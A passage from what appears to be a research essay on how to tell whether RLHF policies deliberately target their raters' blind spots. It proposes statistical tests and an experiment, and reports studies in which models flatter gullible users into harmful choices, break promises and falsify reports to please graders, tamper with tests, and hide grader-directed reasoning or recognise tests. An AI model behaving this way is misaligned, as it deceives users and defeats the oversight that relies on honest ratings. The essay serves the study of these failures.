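A newer benchmark may not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too.

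The remedy is to have experts check a random sample of answers from each checkpoint without seeing whether the answers matched the key, whether raters approved them, or which checkpoint produced them. The sample should include cases where the raters and the key agree. If experts review only the answers that raters approved and the key rejected, every correction they make to the key will shrink the measured gap, and they will miss wrong answers that both accepted.

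### When the raters change

Researchers often collect ratings for a later checkpoint weeks after those for an earlier one. By then, raters may have learned to spot the model's usual mistakes, which would lower the false positive rate and could hide a widening gap. They may also have become tired and careless, or people with different standards may have replaced them.

Kirchner and colleagues ran into this problem in a pilot study. Besides their helpful model, they had trained a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that would convince the small checking model. Over a month, ten people judged the sneaky solutions, starting with those from the earliest training rounds. Their accuracy fell from round to round, as one would expect if the solutions were becoming more deceptive. But Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data, and they label the result potentially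 flawed.

In the main study, 75 people judged randomly assigned solutions from all checkpoints, so a tired rater was equally likely to be judging an early checkpoint or a late one. Each person worked for at most four hours. Raters weren't told whether their verdicts were right, which gave them less opportunity to learn.

If a new checkpoint appears after the first ratings are complete, researchers can mix its answers with a fresh sample from the starting model and have people rate both together. Suppose approval of the starting model's answers was 50% in January and is 58% in March. The starting model hasn't changed, so the raters' standards probably have. Comparing the new checkpoint's approval in March with the starting model's in January would then overstate the increase by about 8 points.

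A null test can check the whole measurement procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero. For an approval–correctness gap, researchers would draw two sets of answers from one checkpoint and treat them as if they came from different checkpoints. The 95% interval for the change in the gap should exclude zero in about one such test in 20. If it does so much more often, the interval is too narrow or the procedure treats the two sets differently.

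## Which tests can tell targeting from selection?

Once researchers have ruled out sampling error, faulty answer keys and changing raters as causes of a widening gap, they still need to explain it. They can try to reproduce the gap by reweighting the starting model's answers, show the same answers to other raters, change what the prompt reveals about the rater, or study the policy's reasoning and internal activations. Selection can itself produce a policy that targets, so each test's result means little until we know what result to expect from selection alone.

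### Comparing the policy with reweighted answers

If training only reweighted the starting model's answers, the trained policy should match the selection-only baseline at the same average training score, including in its false positive rate and in particular behaviors such as inventing quotations. A larger approval–correctness gap than the baseline's means that training did something more.

Reinforcement learning moves further in KL divergence than selection does for a similar effect, so matching it to the selection baseline on KL would give the baseline too much selection. Where selection widens the approval–correctness gap, this could hide a real excess in the gap under reinforcement learning.

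Sampling also becomes impractical for heavily trained policies. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws per prompt to move that far. Exponential reweighting can need far more. In the earlier example with normal distributions, 485 million reweighted answers would carry only as much information as one unweighted answer.

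There is a way around this, because a language model can compute how likely it is to write any given text. The formula that Shapira and colleagues use for ideal KL-regularized training implies that, for any two answers $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt $x$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)} = \beta\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,]$$

The average weight $Z_x$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose $A$ contains an invented quotation, $B$ doesn't, and the reward model gives them equal scores. If the starting model was ten times as likely to write $B$, reweighting leaves $B$ ten times as likely. A trained policy that is three times as likely to write $A$ has shifted the odds by a factor of 30, and the reward explains none of that shift. Over many such pairs, researchers can check whether answers with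 invented quotations gained more probability than reweighting by score would give them.

The check is noisy because real training stops short of the ideal policy. Small changes in the probability of each word also add up over a long answer, so the two answers in a pair should have similar lengths.

Training on some prompts can change the answers to others, so an excess over the baseline is not yet evidence of targeting. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a model that learned to game programming tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, although the training did not reward sycophancy. An excess also doesn't mean that training created a behavior. Wahi points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, so training may only have made a very rare behavior common.

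Finding no excess proves even less. The starting model was trained on advertisements, political speeches and sales scripts, and may already tailor its persuasion to the reader. If it does, reweighting its answers could reproduce a policy that targets.

### The same answers, different raters

Suppose the false positive rate rose from 30% to 60%, according to the ratings used in training. Asking other people to judge the same answers can show whose errors caused the increase. The figures in this table are invented.

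| Who judges the wrong answers | Starting model | Trained policy | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training raters, original ratings | 30% | 60% | +30 |
| Training raters, judging again | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| Fresh raters from the same pool | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Fresh raters with a tool that checks quotations | 12% | 15% | +3 |

Here 5 points of the rise come from transient noise, which disappears when the same people judge again. Another 5 come from errors specific to the training raters. The remaining 20 also appear with fresh raters, but 17 of those disappear when raters can check quotations. The comparison has to use the rises rather than final approval rates, because better-equipped raters approve fewer wrong answers from any model.

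When a reward model supplied the training score, nobody rated the answers that training favored. The reward model's predicted verdicts then replace the original ratings, so the first 5 points would also include the reward model's mistakes.

Selection and targeting both predict that approval will rise less among raters who check different things. Selection favors errors that the training raters missed, while targeting exploits a weakness that other raters may not share. Having new raters score the same answers can't separate the two explanations, because the policy produced those answers before the new raters were chosen and couldn't adapt to them. But if the rise disappears with new raters, there is no longer a widening gap to explain.

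The raters in Wen and colleagues' study took no part in training, so noise in the training ratings can't explain the result. Wen and colleagues did not add raters with a quotation checker, who would have caught the reading model's invented evidence but not the real sentences it used misleadingly. The shoppers in *RLHS* who gave a second rating after learning what they had bought come closer to a panel of raters who miss different errors.

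### Changing what the prompt reveals about the rater

A cue test checks for targeting directly by collecting new answers to the same question while changing only what the prompt reveals about the rater.

Williams and colleagues ran the most informative tests of this kind, using simulated users. In their therapy setting, a user described a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft and wanted support for giving in to it. Training started from the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a second copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

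The prompt contained notes about the user, including traits such as gullibility. One gullible user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, and a trained chatbot called the plan clever.

Williams and colleagues also tried other cues. In these versions, half of the users were gullible.

| What distinguished the two groups | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
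| Favorite color, red or blue | Misled users who liked red, and learned to do so faster than with character traits |
| Obvious hints in the user's message | Also learned faster than with character traits |
| Subtle hints in the user's message | Had difficulty telling the groups apart after one message, but not after two |
| Nothing until the user replied | Gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% with the others |

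The result for color is especially useful because there is no obvious reason for a starting model to associate liking red with gullibility, so the chatbot must have learned the connection from the ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may have slowed training by making the model respond more cautiously at first.

The 20% error rate in the last row is what we would expect from a policy that guesses which kind of user it has. In the earlier example, a false answer gained 40 points of approval from credulous users and lost 50 from careful ones. It therefore raised average approval only when the chance that the user was credulous exceeded 50/90, or 56%. If only 2% of users are credulous, a cue has to be about 61 times as common among them as among careful users to reach that threshold. Favorite color could easily meet this requirement because it separated the groups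 perfectly.

General tests can also miss rare targeting. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored no differently from the starting model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A cue test can miss targeting too if researchers try the wrong cue.

Ordinary annotators are harder to target than users because the prompt usually contains no information about who will judge the answer. Williams and colleagues infer that a policy can then exploit only weaknesses that all annotators share. They make an exception for annotators who converse with the model themselves, whose messages may reveal something about them. For other annotators, a cue test has to vary facts about the task that affect what they can check, such as document length.

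### How selection produces sensitivity to a cue

None of these results requires anything beyond selection. In Shapira and colleagues' formulas, the prompt includes everything that the policy can see, so prompts with different cues can get different weights. Let $p_u$ be the share of misleading answers that the starting model gives when the prompt contains cue $u$, and let $q_u$ be the share after reweighting. Then

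$$\log\frac{q_u}{1-q_u} = \log\frac{p_u}{1-p_u} + \log\frac{m_1(u)}{m_0(u)}$$

where $m_1(u)$ and $m_0(u)$ are the average weights of misleading answers and all other answers under that cue. If gullible users like red and reward misleading answers, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is higher for red than for blue. In the example with credulous and careful users, every round of selection multiplied the ratio between the two groups' odds of a false answer by 12.

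If the cue was unrelated to the rewards, $m_1/m_0$ is the same for both colors, so reweighting multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by the same factor for each. Researchers can use this as a control by assigning cues at random during training. If the cue's effect on the odds still grows, the growth must have a cause other than reweighting.

The comparison here should use odds instead of percentages. Suppose the starting model misleads 1% of users who like blue and 2% of those who like red. If training multiplies the odds of a misleading answer by 50 for both groups, the shares become 34% and 51%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 17, although the policy is no more sensitive to color preference than before.

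Researchers can also separate the cue from the weakness after training, for example by giving careful users the favorite color that used to mark gullible ones. If the policy matched the starting model's answers reweighted by these users' own ratings, it would give them honest advice. A policy that has learned to rely on color will mislead them anyway and lose their approval. That result would confirm that the policy relies on the cue, but it would not rule out that the policy learned to do so through selection alone.

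### A weakness that training never rewarded

If a model adapts to a weakness that no training rater had, that is stronger evidence of something beyond a learned association, because the training ratings can't have favored the trick that exploits it. Testers still have to run the starting model on the same prompts, because it may have been able to exploit the weakness before training.

The closest existing experiment involves automated graders instead of people. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what OpenAI's o3 model believed about its grader and tested whether its behavior changed to match. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run intended to improve o3's abilities, with no safety training.

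Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, so there was no behavior to imitate. The researchers did not describe the preferences in the prompt because models may recognize this as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

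They trained two copies of each checkpoint on documents describing opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The grader and the leadership had to conflict because a model might otherwise follow the grader on the assumption that its developers wanted whatever the grader rewarded.

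Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed for the work. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. Before the fine-tuning, it already broke the promise about as often as the copy at 87%, so believing that the grader was ruthless hardly changed its behavior, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the task required the model to falsify a report.

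The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 kinds of programming task, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, its behavior changed comparatively little over training. If later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents or obeying authorities, behavior in these comparisons should have changed too.

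The style preferences were fictional, so o3's training had presumably never rewarded them. The late checkpoint therefore had a general tendency to do what it believed the grader would reward, rather than just a set of tricks that had worked before. Ordinary selection could have produced this tendency, since it would earn a high score in almost any training task, but a policy that has it could respond to weaknesses that no training rater had.

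The experiment does not show that a policy will exploit a human rater's blind spot, because following a known preference is different from finding an error that the rater will miss. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and fine-tuning might have changed more than the intended beliefs. Even the early checkpoint broke promises less often after either kind of fine-tuning than before, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty.

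Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method generally identified the right authority, but on three of four tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to that model being weakly trained, which is plausible but hard to verify.

A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where both had learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. One model's average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 without this training. The other's was 15 points, compared with 2. Learning to cheat on tests thus seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general.

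### What models write and represent about graders

Selection alone can make persuasive errors common, whether or not the policy reasons about its raters. If a policy targets its raters, we might expect its written reasoning to mention them, or its internal activations to encode what they can check, but neither has to happen in a form researchers can detect.

Written reasoning can mislead, as a therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues shows. They trained it without a private scratchpad, then gave it one. Its notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The chatbot was clearly treating gullible users differently, but a reader who believed its notes would usually have seen misplaced concern instead of an attempt to win approval.

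Larger models have begun to write explicitly about graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It reports that such reasoning became more common during part of o3's capabilities training, in games and in tests of both ability and alignment.

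In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint decided to satisfy the grader. They chose this example deliberately, so it can't show how common the behavior is. On tests designed to provoke the behavior, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they acted to please it without writing about it.

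Internal activations can reveal some of this unwritten reasoning. Højmark and colleagues summarize two of Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on tests of new models. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5's activations, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

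This last result is stronger evidence than a probe that only detects a representation, because it indicates that the model was using the representation to earn reward. But a model can earn more reward by thinking about the grader and still give correct answers, just as a programmer who asks what the hidden tests will check may write a better program. To connect the representation to an approval–correctness gap, researchers would have to show that suppressing it reduces misleading answers, mainly when the rater is likely to miss the error.

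These findings undermine the reason Gao and colleagues gave in 2022 for expecting no manipulation, which was that their models were too weak. Some current models can work out how someone will grade them and act on it, so weakness is no longer a good reason to rule out manipulation. Williams and colleagues' chatbot suggests that targeting never required much ability. It had 8 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for the largest policy in the 2022 study, and could learn a link as arbitrary as one between gullibility and a favorite color. Greater ability probably matters more for adapting to weaknesses that the model was never rewarded for exploiting in training.

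The behavior of o3 is not evidence about what Wen and colleagues' policies had learned, so none of this changes the findings from the experiments on smaller models.

A policy's reasoning and activations also can't establish its ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. Both should do what the grader rewards as long as one is present. Their method measures this shared behavior and doesn't try to tell the two motives apart.

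### An experiment that combines the tests

The following experiment would combine these tests. The policy answers questions about long passages and, unlike the policy in Wen and colleagues' reading task, always receives the whole passage. It must support each answer with quotations and their paragraph numbers, so a program can identify invented quotations. People working without a time limit supply the answer key.

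Two groups of raters each have three minutes per answer. One group has a tool that searches the passage and marks invented quotations, while the other has no tool. Their ratings train a reward model that sees the same prompt as the policy, and researchers train three policies from the same starting model:

- For the first policy, the prompt accurately describes the tool that the rater has.
- For the second, the prompt describes one of the two conditions at random, so it reveals nothing about the rater.
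- For the third, the reward is true correctness, to show how much of any rise in the false positive rate comes from a change in the remaining errors.

Selection predicts that the first policy will invent more quotations when the prompt describes a rater with no tool. Researchers can use the odds formula to predict how much more, once they have scored the starting model's answers with the reward model. For the second policy, the rater description should affect the odds no more than it did before training. If the reward model has learned to score answers differently under the two descriptions, researchers have to use those scores in the formula instead of assuming that they are equal.

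After training, all three policies and the starting model receive prompts about a new kind of rater, whose tool searches only the first half of the passage in some prompts and only the second half in others. A policy that adapts will claim that its invented quotations come from the half the tool can't search. Training gave it no reason to prefer either half, because raters had always had either a tool that searched the whole passage or no tool.

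Fresh raters then judge a mix of answers from the starting model and several checkpoints. Some raters have the tool and others don't, and another group has an hour per answer instead of three minutes. Researchers compare the first two policies with the selection-only baseline at equal training scores. For checkpoints that have moved too far for sampling, they compare answer probabilities instead. If the policies write out their reasoning, researchers also record how often the rater's tool appears in it. They should not penalize these passages in training, because the policy might learn to leave them out.

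Human ratings would be the main expense. As calculated earlier, detecting a 5-point change in the gap takes about 2,800 answers per checkpoint without pairing. The cue tests are much cheaper because a program counts the invented quotations. If about 30% of wrong answers contain one, 330 wrong answers under each cue give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Comparing that difference between two policies would take about 660 wrong answers under each cue for each policy.

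The experiment also needs cases where researchers already know the answer. A policy trained with simulated raters whose favorite color is perfectly informative should fail the cue test. For the baseline comparison, the known case could be the model in *Adversarial Reward Auditing* that deliberately searches for flaws in a reward model. If the tests miss these cases, a negative result for an ordinary policy is very weak evidence against targeting.

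The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes for the first policy, provided the starting model does not already show the same sensitivity to either cue.

| Gap larger than the baseline's? | Fresh raters approve more wrong answers? | Inventions depend on the trained cue? | Inventions move to the unsearched half? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Noise or errors peculiar to the training raters |
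| No | Yes | No | No | Selection of errors that raters share |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Changes that spread between prompts, such as a more confident style |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Targeting that selection can fully explain |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Targeting, plus changes that reweighting doesn't explain |
| Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Targeting and adaptation to a new weakness |

A "no" in the test with half a passage is weaker evidence than a "yes", because the policy may behave honestly if it recognizes the unusual prompt as a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 appears to largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal activations, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior. Researchers could repeat the test with the usual prompt and teach the policy about the new tool through synthetic documents, as Højmark and colleagues did.
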